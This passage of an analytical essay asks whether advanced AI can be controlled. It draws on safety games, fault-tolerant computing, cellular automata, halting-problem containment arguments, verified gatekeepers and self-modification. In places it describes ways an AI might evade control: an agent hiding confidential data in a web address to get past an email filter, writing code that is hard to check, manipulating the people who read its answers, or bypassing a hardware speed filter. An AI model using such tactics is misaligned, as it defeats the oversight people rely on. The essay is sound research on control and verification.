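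Now suppose the controller has no sensor, but knows that the level starts at 2 and remembers everything it has done since. Let U be the total it adds over two steps. The level is then 2 + U plus whatever the weather has added, which can be any whole number from −2 to 2. At most three of these five consecutive levels are safe, so for every controller there is weather that takes the tank out of the safe range by the second step. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller chose U, so greater intelligence would not help.

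The blind controller is also unlikely to survive for long by luck. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the chance of two +1s in a row is 1/9, and so is the chance of two −1s. At any level, whatever the blind controller does, at least one of these sequences is fatal. The chance of lasting 100 steps, or 50 pairs of steps, is therefore at most (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3 percent. A controller that knew w in advance could cancel it, but nobody in this world has a forecast.

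Now suppose the controller has its sensor back, and the weather can add any whole number from −2 to 2. Whatever level the controller chooses, the weather can change it to any of five consecutive levels, so every controller can fail at the first step. Even a perfect forecast can't always prevent failure. If the level starts at 2 and the weather adds 2 twice, the controller can remove at most 2 in that time, so the level still reaches 4.

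Control of the tank can thus be guaranteed permanently in one version, but no possible mind can control it in two others. One of those two differs from the first version by a sensor, and the other by a single number. This counts against both the idea that enough intelligence can control anything and the idea that nothing can be controlled.

### Which states can be defended

For any finite world of this kind, we can use a standard procedure to identify the states from which control is possible. Computer scientists call such a world a *safety game*, in which one player (here the controller) tries to avoid the bad states forever and an opponent (here the weather) tries to force one. A state is defensible if the controller has a rule that, starting there, avoids the bad states forever whatever the opponent does.

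*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the procedure, which starts with the set of bad states. It adds each state where it is the opponent's turn and at least one move leads into the set, and each state where it is the controller's turn and every move leads into the set. This step repeats until there is nothing more to add. The finished set, called the *attractor*, contains exactly the states from which the opponent can force the game into a bad state. All other states are defensible, and the controller only has to keep choosing moves that stay among them.

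In a larger tank, levels 1 to 6 are safe, and the controller and the weather can each change the level by at most 1 per step. A faulty valve adds one more unit in any step that starts at level 4 or higher. From level 6, the controller can remove one unit, but the valve adds it back and the weather can then raise the level to 7, so level 6 is lost. Level 5 is then lost because the weather can raise the tank to 6 in the same way, and level 4 is lost because the weather can raise it to 5. From level 3, the controller can lower the level to 2, and the weather then leaves it between 1 and 3. The procedure stops there, and the defensible levels are 1, 2 and 3.

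At level 4 the tank is still well inside the safe range, but no controller can guarantee that it will stay there. The last chance to rule out an overflow comes three steps before it happens.

A theorem in *Games on Graphs* (2024) implies that from each starting state in these games, either the controller has a strategy that always works or the opponent has one that beats every controller. The result applies to finite worlds in which both sides can see the whole state. Porter's question of whether some mind could succeed has an exact answer there, which a computer can find. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the time needed is proportional to the number of possible moves.

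The procedure is fast for a tank with six levels. But a plant with 100 valves, each open or shut, has about 10³⁰ possible settings, so nobody could apply the procedure to a detailed description of the Earth. The procedure also tests only whether control is guaranteed in the worst case. Without that guarantee, a tank at level 4 may still last for years if the weather seldom adds water three times in a row.

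### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The tank's controller never breaks down, but real controllers are made of parts that do. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) supposed that every part of a computing machine gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates, independently of the others.

Without correction, such a machine soon becomes useless. If a memory consists of one part feeding its output back to itself, the chance that it is still right after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. When ε is 0.005, this is about 68 percent after 100 cycles and barely above 50 percent after 1,000.

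One remedy is to build three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 0.01, one vote reduces an error rate of 10 percent to 3.7 percent. A second vote reduces it to 1.4 percent, and with further votes it settles just above 1 percent. But if ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting raises the error rate towards one half, however low it was at the start. As in the tank, control by this method is possible only on one side of a threshold.

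Von Neumann also avoided a seemingly stricter limit by changing what counts as an answer, so in Petillo's terms the contradiction was only apparent. The limit applies when a single part produces the machine's answer, because the machine then can't be more reliable than that part and its error rate can't fall below ε. In von Neumann's design, a bundle of N wires carries each message instead of a single wire. The message is "yes" if at least 93 percent of the wires are on and "no" if at most 7 percent are, so no single part decides the answer.

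With ε at 0.005, von Neumann estimated that an operation fails about 3 percent of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, about 4 times in a million with 5,000, and about twice in ten billion with 10,000. To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. A quarter more wires would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. Building such a computer was impractical in 1952, as von Neumann said, but no longer impossible in principle. If ε is above 0.0107, however, this scheme doesn't work with any number of wires.

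The calculations assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine. If a single event can disable all 14,000 wires at once, a bundle is not much safer than a single wire. So the fact that parts fail is not enough to show that no controller can succeed in our world. An argument for that conclusion could be based on failures being too frequent or affecting too many parts at once.

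### Memory under permanent noise

In von Neumann's machines, faults corrupt the signals but leave the wiring intact. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács (2018) also allowed faults to damage the machine's organisation. A *cellular automaton* is an array of identical cells, each with a small number of possible states. At every step, all cells use the same rule to update their states based on their own state and those of their neighbours. Gács asked whether a line of such cells can remember anything if faults keep putting cells into the wrong state forever.

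The faults need not be independent. An adversary may arrange them, as long as the chance that faults strike k particular cells in the same step is at most εᵏ. Keeping a spare copy is not enough, because both copies will go wrong between one comparison and the next. As Gács (1986) put it in an earlier paper, stored information decays, so the system has to maintain it actively.

Large blocks of wrong cells will sometimes appear by chance. Andrei Toom discovered a simple rule that removes them on a flat grid. Each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-eastern corner of a wrong block has two correct neighbours that outvote it, so the block shrinks from that corner. This doesn't work on a line. A cell at the edge of a block of 1s among 0s has 1s on one side and 0s on the other, and those states don't show which side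 is wrong.

Gács's solution is a hierarchy of automata. The cells of the first form groups called colonies. The cells in a colony correct one another and together act as one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Its cells form colonies that act as the cells of a third, and so on. Roughly two separate pieces of damage at one level are needed to cause one piece of damage at the next, so the error rate is roughly squared at each level. Leaving constants aside, one error in ten thousand becomes one in a hundred million, and then one in 10¹⁶.

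The colonies exist only as information in the cells, so faults can damage them too. A fault may produce a false colony that looks as legitimate to its neighbours as a real one, which reminded Gács of viruses and cancer. Cells that conflict with their neighbours therefore empty themselves, and the neighbours rebuild what was there.

Gács proved that some rule of this kind works if the noise is weak enough. On an infinite line, each cell has a more than 2/3 chance of showing the right value at any moment, however late. Other theorems in the paper extend the result from memory to computation. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes the automaton as stable against "any amount of noise", but the theorem holds only if the noise stays below some small level.

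This world shows that a system can indefinitely preserve what it was built to preserve, even if all its parts keep failing. But the proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

The line has to be infinite, because in any finite line enough faults will eventually happen together to destroy the stored information. But the time the information lasts grows faster than any fixed power of the line's length. A long enough line would therefore preserve it for a thousand years, though not forever, and *Limits to Control* uses both standards.

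A more important assumption is that faults change the states of cells but never the rule. Gács built the repair program into the rule because faults could corrupt a program stored in the cells. A machine that rewrites its code and replaces its hardware may have nothing protected in this way. The laws of physics can't be corrupted, but they don't contain a program for repairing machines. This difference could support Ellen's argument, which is about machinery that keeps changing itself, but someone would still have to show that no such machinery could protect its repair program well enough.

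Correcting errors also means getting rid of information about them. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) reports that noise quickly wipes out all memory in a world with a reversible rule, where every state has exactly one predecessor. Physical machines can get rid of the information about errors as heat. But Gács observes that a three-dimensional self-correcting array of this kind can't be built to arbitrary size, because every cell steadily produces heat and needs its own route for that heat to escape. This is a physical limit on the size of such a device, but it doesn't rule out a device of useful size.

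### Could a corner of the Game of Life control the rest?

The tank and Gács's line only have to keep something as it is. An AI might also have to impose order on a large and messy environment. Alex Flint posed a problem of this kind in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid in which each cell is live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. People have built computers out of patterns in this world, but most of these break if a single stray cell touches them.

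Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, imagined a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the starting pattern in one corner, a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells that makes up one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. The other cells start in random states, which you can't see when you choose. Flint asked whether some pattern in the corner would make the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

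No pattern can produce a smiley face for every possible filling of the rest of the grid, as Richard Kennaway showed with a short proof. Suppose the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, and everything else is empty. The grid then looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees, and it always will, because the rules treat all directions alike. It can therefore never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie Steiner argued more generally that the rest of the grid might contain a rival pattern built to draw something else. They can't both succeed, so no controller, however intelligent, can be sure of defeating an equal.

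Flint therefore asked instead for a pattern that works for at least 99 percent of fillings. With this change, rivals are no longer a serious obstacle. By a rule of thumb from the discussion of *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, a random area of A cells can be expected to contain any given pattern of up to about log₂ A cells. For 10⁶⁰ cells this is about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square, which is surely too small for an intelligent opponent. The target also has to be simple and approximate, because there are 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ possible pictures on the grid but only 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ patterns for the corner. For any given filling, almost all exact pictures are therefore out of reach.

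The remaining problem is one of engineering. A random region of Life soon settles into what hobbyists call ash, a scatter of small patterns that stay still or repeat. The controller would have to clear the ash without being destroyed by the debris, and at first nobody knew how. Dave Greene, from the Game of Life community, later reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made a clearing method look much more likely, though still unproven. Greene thought a very slow builder of smiley faces might succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Another commenter expected that no pattern in Life could survive random surroundings, but that patterns in other, less fragile automata could.

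Flint suggested that any pattern that succeeded would essentially have to be an AI. Several commenters disagreed. They argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a routine that clears one patch should clear them all, and the pattern could follow it without general intelligence. If they are right, the answer depends mainly on whether the rules of Life allow sturdy walls and reliable clearing tools, because a cleverer pattern could not make up for their absence.

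Mathematicians have since proved that Life has targets that no controller can reach. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a finite patch that can be present at one step only if it was already in the same place at the step before. Flint's player could put this patch in the corner at the start, but no pattern could build it anywhere else.

*The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) constructs a finite pattern that can appear in a grid after any number of steps. The same is true of a copy rotated by 90 degrees. But the paper proves that no grid that could have arisen after arbitrarily many steps contains both, however far apart they are. The first pattern can appear only if a vertical striped lane ran through its position at earlier steps, and the lane must have been longer the further back one looks. The rotated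 pattern requires a horizontal lane of the same kind. Far enough back, the two lanes must have crossed, which would require a cell at the crossing to be both live and dead.

These are strict impossibility results for all minds in one particular world, but they rule out only certain exact patterns. A grid can resemble a smiley face without containing any of those patterns, so the results don't settle Flint's question.

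It is also hard to work out in general which patterns in the Game of Life can lead to which others. Salo and Törmä showed that deciding whether one finite pattern can ever give way to another in the same place is PSPACE-hard. Their *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023) proved that no procedure can determine, for every repeating pattern that fills the plane, whether anything could have preceded it. When they began this work, Life had been popular for about fifty years, yet almost nothing was known for certain about the limits of its long-run behaviour. If it is this hard to say what a controller could do in a world with such simple rules, confident claims that control is possible or impossible in our own world need very good arguments.

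### What a simple model leaves out

Someone asked Ellen for a short, fully specified argument for uncontrollability, based on a simple set-up. Ellen replied that a simple toy model would not be fully specified, and that a full specification would have so many steps that most people would give up. The person later agreed that the request was unreasonable, but still thought that even an incomplete toy model would help a lot in explaining the argument. In another exchange, Ellen rejected a conclusion about alignment drawn from a mathematical model because one of the model's assumptions doesn't hold in the real world.

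The objection is right that regulating a tank with a float and a valve is no reason to feel safer about self-maintaining machinery spread over the Earth. The machinery would have none of the tank's advantages, which are a single quantity that matters, weather that stays within known limits and a sensor that never wears out.

But the toy world can still show where an argument is missing a premise. Ellen expects control to fail mainly because a system can control only a tiny portion of its effects, while selection acts on all of them. We can test whether this is enough by adding 999 other quantities to the first tank, such as the colour of the water and the temperature of the pipes. These can change in any way, and the controller can't see or influence them, so it now controls one quantity in a thousand. The rule u = 2 − x still keeps the level safe for ever, as long as the weather and the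 other quantities together change the level by at most 1 per step. If together they can change it by 2, any controller can fail immediately.

Whether control succeeds therefore depends on how strongly the uncontrolled effects act on the few conditions that people need to survive, and on whether the controller can detect the change in time and push back at least as hard. The share of effects that a system controls is not enough to determine the outcome. Neither is the fact that a pressure never stops, since a controller that can remove one unit per step can offset a steady push of +1 for ever.

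Ellen believes that the uncontrolled effects of self-maintaining machinery would win this contest. The argument needs a reason why they would win against every controller, and its defenders could use a toy world of their own to give one. It might contain machine parts that copy themselves with small variations, and an overseer that can inspect and repair only some of them at each step. If every overseer failed there, one could ask, as with von Neumann's error rates, whether the result holds for all copying and repair rates or only beyond some threshold. If there is a threshold, the next task would be to find out which side of it real machinery would be on.

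## Can any procedure tell safe programs from unsafe ones?

An AI is a program, so one way to keep it safe would be to check every program before running it and run only those that pass. Nobody would have to outwit the AI while it was running. According to the best-known impossibility argument about AI, no such check can exist. The argument rests on a theorem from the 1930s that applies to every checker, so it looks like the kind of fact Porter was asking for.

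### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it is often, but not always, easy to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program n and uses D to check whether n would stop when given its own code. G runs for ever if D answers yes, and stops if D answers no. When G is given its own code, it runs for ever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run for ever. D is wrong either way, so D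 cannot exist.

The same is true of safety. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P in a sealed simulation and then does something harmful, such as opening every valve in a chemical plant. Nothing happens outside the computer while P is running, so the new program is unsafe if and only if P halts. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

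Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. He proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain instruction, which are easy to check.

These results also apply to any human or superhuman checker whose reasoning a computer could in principle carry out, no matter how intelligent the checker is or how much time it has.

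### Every checker has a blind spot, but not the same one

By the theorem, every checker fails to judge some program correctly. But no single program makes every checker fail. Any given program is either safe or unsafe, so it is judged correctly either by a checker that calls everything safe or by one that calls everything unsafe. This doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which checker is right, but it shows that a single program can't be undecidable. The Goldbach program remains unsettled because nobody has found the proof that would settle it, and somebody still might.

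Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker cannot clear. Suppose the checker clears a program only if there is a machine-verifiable proof of its safety, and never clears an unsafe program. Let q be a program that searches for such a proof about itself and does harm if it finds one. If the checker could clear q, q would find the proof and do harm, and the checker would have cleared an unsafe program. So the checker never clears q, and q never finds a proof and never does harm. Pérez-Acle built short programs of this kind for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker.

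We now know that q is safe, so we can add it to the checker's list by hand, and the checker will still never clear an unsafe program. But the improved checker will fail to clear some other safe program, and so will every later version.

It therefore matters whether the checker or the program comes first. An adversary who writes programs after developers have settled on a checker can always find one that the checker fails on, but developers who already have the program can look for a proof specific to it.

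### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. A superintelligent machine is a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output.
2. To contain the machine, a controller must block R when it would harm people and allow it to run otherwise.
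3. The controller therefore needs a procedure that determines, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
4. There is no such procedure, because it would solve the halting problem.
5. R can simulate any program, D can include any input, and R's language contains an operation that harms people.
6. So no procedure can solve the containment problem.

Step 4 is a theorem, and the doubtful steps are 2, 3 and 5.

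Step 2 requires a controller to prevent all harm and never block a harmless action. A controller that blocks everything meets only the first requirement. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a controller could prevent all harm if it also blocked some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people must accept a small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. They may be right, but those errors could all be unnecessary refusals.

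Step 3 requires a verdict on every program, although containing one machine requires a verdict only on that machine. Step 5 is meant to close this gap. If R can behave like any program, depending on its input, then no procedure can determine for every input whether R will do harm. But such an R is clearly unsafe to build, because it will run any program it is given, including one that calls the harmful operation.

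The proof also assumes that the simulated program is harmless while it runs, because it is cut off from the outside world. So the ability to carry out any computation is dangerous only when combined with free access to harmful operations, and a designer could restrict that access without limiting what can be computed.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but reject this approach because they think problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change "forbid the limitations" it would impose. This is the weakest point of their argument, because they don't show that a machine must be able to run every program, with unrestricted powers, to help with an epidemic.

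The example they used to illustrate how hard containment would be has since shown that people can classify particular programs without a general procedure. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had been able to classify about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

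### Does an AI that writes code bring back arbitrary programs?

CSER replies that we need to judge only particular programs and can write them so that they are easy to judge. As part of this reply, it answers step 5 directly by saying that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason.

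CSER wrote this in 2021, and AI agents now routinely write and run programs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann wrote that these agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months.

Allowing a system to learn does not necessarily mean that engineers must deal with arbitrary programs again. Training changes the numbers inside a neural network, which may change its answers in ways nobody foresaw. But in an ordinary network, training does not change the sequence of additions and multiplications that produces each answer. If engineers have proved something for all possible values of those numbers, such as that every answer takes a fixed number of steps, it remains true after training.

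Writing and running code in a general-purpose language does bring them back. The system then contains an interpreter, and its behavior depends on programs that did not exist when the developers checked it. CSER's comparison with people offers little reassurance here, because an AI trying to get past its checker would have a reason to write programs that are hard to judge.

But CSER's main point still applies to the programs that the AI writes. Each is a particular program that a gatekeeper (a person or program that decides what may run) can examine before it runs. The gatekeeper can also require the AI to write the program in a checkable form or supply a proof of its safety. The gatekeeper's task is impossible only if it must accept every safe program.

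### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI only from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers is certain to halt.

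If a model always halts and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle test it on every input, though this would usually take an absurd amount of computation. Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's check, whatever the model's objective. For instance, if a model must give the probability that a picture shows a cat, a final step can change any number below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

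Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. That marker might never come, so developers stop the model after a fixed number of pieces. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may also run forever, even if the judge has approved every output. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

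They also suggest giving the AI a penalty that grows with time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the AI is pursuing the goal it was given, which is one of the things a checker was supposed to find out.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that always halts can still be misaligned. Halting makes questions about its behaviour decidable, but the behaviour may still be unsafe. A program's effects may also continue after it halts. An agent that stops after an hour could already have started another program on someone else's computer, and the judge can prevent this only by recognising the output that would start it.

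### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle's paper is about a gatekeeper for programs that an AI has written. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse. Every entry needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, the certificate that a program does something forbidden could be the number of steps it takes to do so. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit.

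Pérez-Acle's first theorem concerns three simple rules and shows that no pair of rulebooks is complete for any of them.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every program that breaks it? | Can they cover every program that keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program is given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

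Under the first rule, anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it perform the forbidden operation, but a program that has run for a million steps without doing so may still perform it on the next one.

Even violations of the second rule are sometimes impossible to confirm. Suppose the two reports agree so far but one is shorter. If the run that produced the shorter report has stopped, the program has revealed something about the secret, but if that run is only slow, the reports may still turn out the same. Under the third rule, an answer to one request is no evidence that the next will be answered, and a request that has no answer yet may still get one.

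A second theorem gives the general condition for certificates to cover a whole category of programs. A finite record of each program's visible behaviour must be enough to place it in the category, whatever it does later. Any rule about visible behaviour must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. No rulebook can cover the whole of the category that program falls into, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules that require something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. This helps only if the visible act is good evidence of safety.

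The theorems assume that programs have no limit on time or memory. For finite machines every such question is decidable, though often only with an impractical amount of computation. Pérez-Acle's software sorted all 2,744 possible three-state machines of one type into 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe.

Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI that understands its gatekeeper and tries to get past it.

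### A checker that may answer "don't know"

A checker is *sound* if every program it clears is safe. Soundness is easy to achieve if the checker may answer "don't know" and the gatekeeper can refuse any program that gets that answer. For example, a checker could clear a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in its code and the program can't run any other code. This checker always answers quickly and never clears an unsafe program. The program q doesn't make it unsound, because a gatekeeper that refuses q only excludes a harmless program.

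The drawback is that it also rejects other harmless programs, some of them useful. In Pérez-Acle's small finite machines, the rule that the forbidden operation must not appear anywhere admitted 72 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47 percent of those with five. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must reject. The eBPF verifier, which is already in use, admits an extension to the core of an operating system only if it can prove the extension safe.

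For some rules, we can avoid even this loss by changing the program instead of judging it. Let W(p) be a program that runs p one step at a time and stops it just before any forbidden operation. W(p) is safe for every p, and we don't need to analyse p to know this. If p was safe, W(p) does exactly what p would have done. So every safe program, including any that a given checker can't clear, has a counterpart with the same visible behaviour that is safe by construction. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harming humans is a single labelled operation, so W would contain the program that no checker can classify.

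The method works only if the wrapper can recognise the forbidden operation and intercept it. It can't make a program answer every request. It also can't enforce "do no harm" in general, because real programming languages have no "harm" instruction, only instructions for actions such as sending a message or turning a motor, which may or may not lead to harm.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes a similar design for AI agents. The agent may compute anything, but it can act only by submitting a request in a fixed format, such as a request to send a certain email, to a layer that either carries it out or refuses. The layer has to judge only the request, not the program behind it, so Rice's theorem does not apply. McCann points out that such a layer will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. In one example, an agent gets round an email filter by hiding confidential data in a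 web address that it then visits. McCann's design would send the web request through the layer too, but someone would still have to write a policy that recognises the hidden data.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove that such a layer works. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action of the permitted type, and shows that the layer preserves the safety property whichever action it returns. Similarly, the rule for the water tank works for all weather within a certain range. The guarantee holds for every mind behind the interface, however intelligent, which refutes any claim that a sufficiently intelligent program can break every restriction.

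It assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the interface and that the property captures what people care about. A system restricted to answering questions can still try to manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence of this risk.

### From proofs about code to guarantees about the world

Engineers have already built useful software with proofs of correctness, such as seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann cites this as evidence that the approach works in principle, but adds that proofs have taken steeply more effort to write as systems get larger. Ammann hopes that AI can now do most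 of that work.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs from software to its effects on the world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. It doesn't matter how developers made the AI or whether they understand its inner workings, as long as the verifier can show that the AI's outputs meet the specification.

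The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, just as a safeguard with a small yearly risk of failure becomes less likely to last as the years pass.

The proposal became the basis of a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI of its own. It moved £18 million to general tools for writing and checking proofs.

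Ammann, who has since taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has dropped a planned funding call for physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. These changes show that the original plan may come too late, but they are not evidence that it was impossible in principle.

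Critics doubt that a proof about code can guarantee what happens in the physical world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had verified that certain bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

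The essay argues that the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reader objected that the actual proposal is less ambitious than the one the essay attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other things, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulation of a body. The objection seems right, but such a machine would not protect against a pathogen that is not on the list.

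In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular tool for testing software objected that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. The model can also fail to match the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they ran on. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory devices.

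Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, raised a related problem. A proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it, and each checker needs checking in turn, without end. He concluded that we can approach certainty but never reach it. This rules out an absolute guarantee that a program is safe, but it would also rule out absolute guarantees in arithmetic. The remaining doubt can be very small, because a program that checks proofs need only be a few hundred lines long, even if the proofs are enormous.

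Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate enough models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

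The second reply is the least convincing, since it usually takes less knowledge to find one way to do harm than to rule out every way. The third reply comes with a concession, because Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if no sufficiently accurate world model is possible, it is presumably impossible to ensure that an AI meets its specification.

A proof that no such model is possible would therefore be a strong argument for uncontrollability, but the examples of viruses and Mars landings show only what science can't model today. A safety proof also may not need detailed predictions. The rule for the tank works even though nobody can forecast the weather, because it needs only a limit on how much the weather can change the water level. To extend the impossibility claim from programs to the world, one would have to show that advanced AI has dangerous effects for which nobody could establish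 even such a limit.

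## Can a mind guarantee its own future decisions?

The second claim in Porter's summary, which Ellen accepted, was that no self-modifying learning system can guarantee anything about its future decisions. If that is true, proving an AI safe before it runs guarantees nothing about what it becomes after rewriting itself.

### Two guarantees that survive learning

Some guarantees hold even for a program that can change itself. Suppose a learning program steers a robot arm, and every command passes through a small fixed filter that reduces any speed above one metre per second to that limit. As with the verified layers between an AI and the world, the proof that commands stay within the limit depends only on the filter, so it still holds if the program learns from experience and rewrites all of its own code.

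This assumes that the hardware runs the filter correctly and that nothing alters it. Keeping the filter in memory that the learner can't write to is not enough, because the arm could slowly unscrew the cover and pull out the chip without breaking the speed limit. The filter must also block actions that would change or bypass it, or its builders must put it out of the arm's reach. Either protection is much harder to prove than the speed limit, because it depends on what surrounds the arm.

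A program can also keep all its guarantees about its decisions by replacing itself only with code it has proved equivalent, meaning that the new code gives the same output for every possible history of inputs. Such a program can still become faster, and it can still learn, since its output may depend on everything it has seen. Each version accepts exactly the replacements that the first version would have accepted, so the rule for accepting replacements stays the same. But the program can never adopt a way of learning or deciding that the first version did not already contain. The guarantees also depend on a sound proof checker and on hardware that copies and runs the code faithfully.

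A proof about code cannot show that the hardware will work as assumed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that proves things about its environment must start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its memory is reliable, so its proofs are no more certain than those assumptions. The evolutionary argument covers whether copies stay faithful over centuries.

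*On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky on what an impossibility proof would have to show, which is one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot modify itself or move to new hardware while knowably keeping its decision system stable, with a low total probability of failure over many such changes. The second is that nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to the results its programmers wanted while its picture of the world keeps changing. A program that accepts only code equivalent to its own is a counterexample to the first claim, if its hardware is reliable enough. The first claim is therefore serious only for a mind that wants successors that reason better than it does, because it cannot work out in advance everything they will do.

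### Gödel, Löb and the obstacle

Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. We write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so T can also express "T proves φ", written □φ. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, if T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

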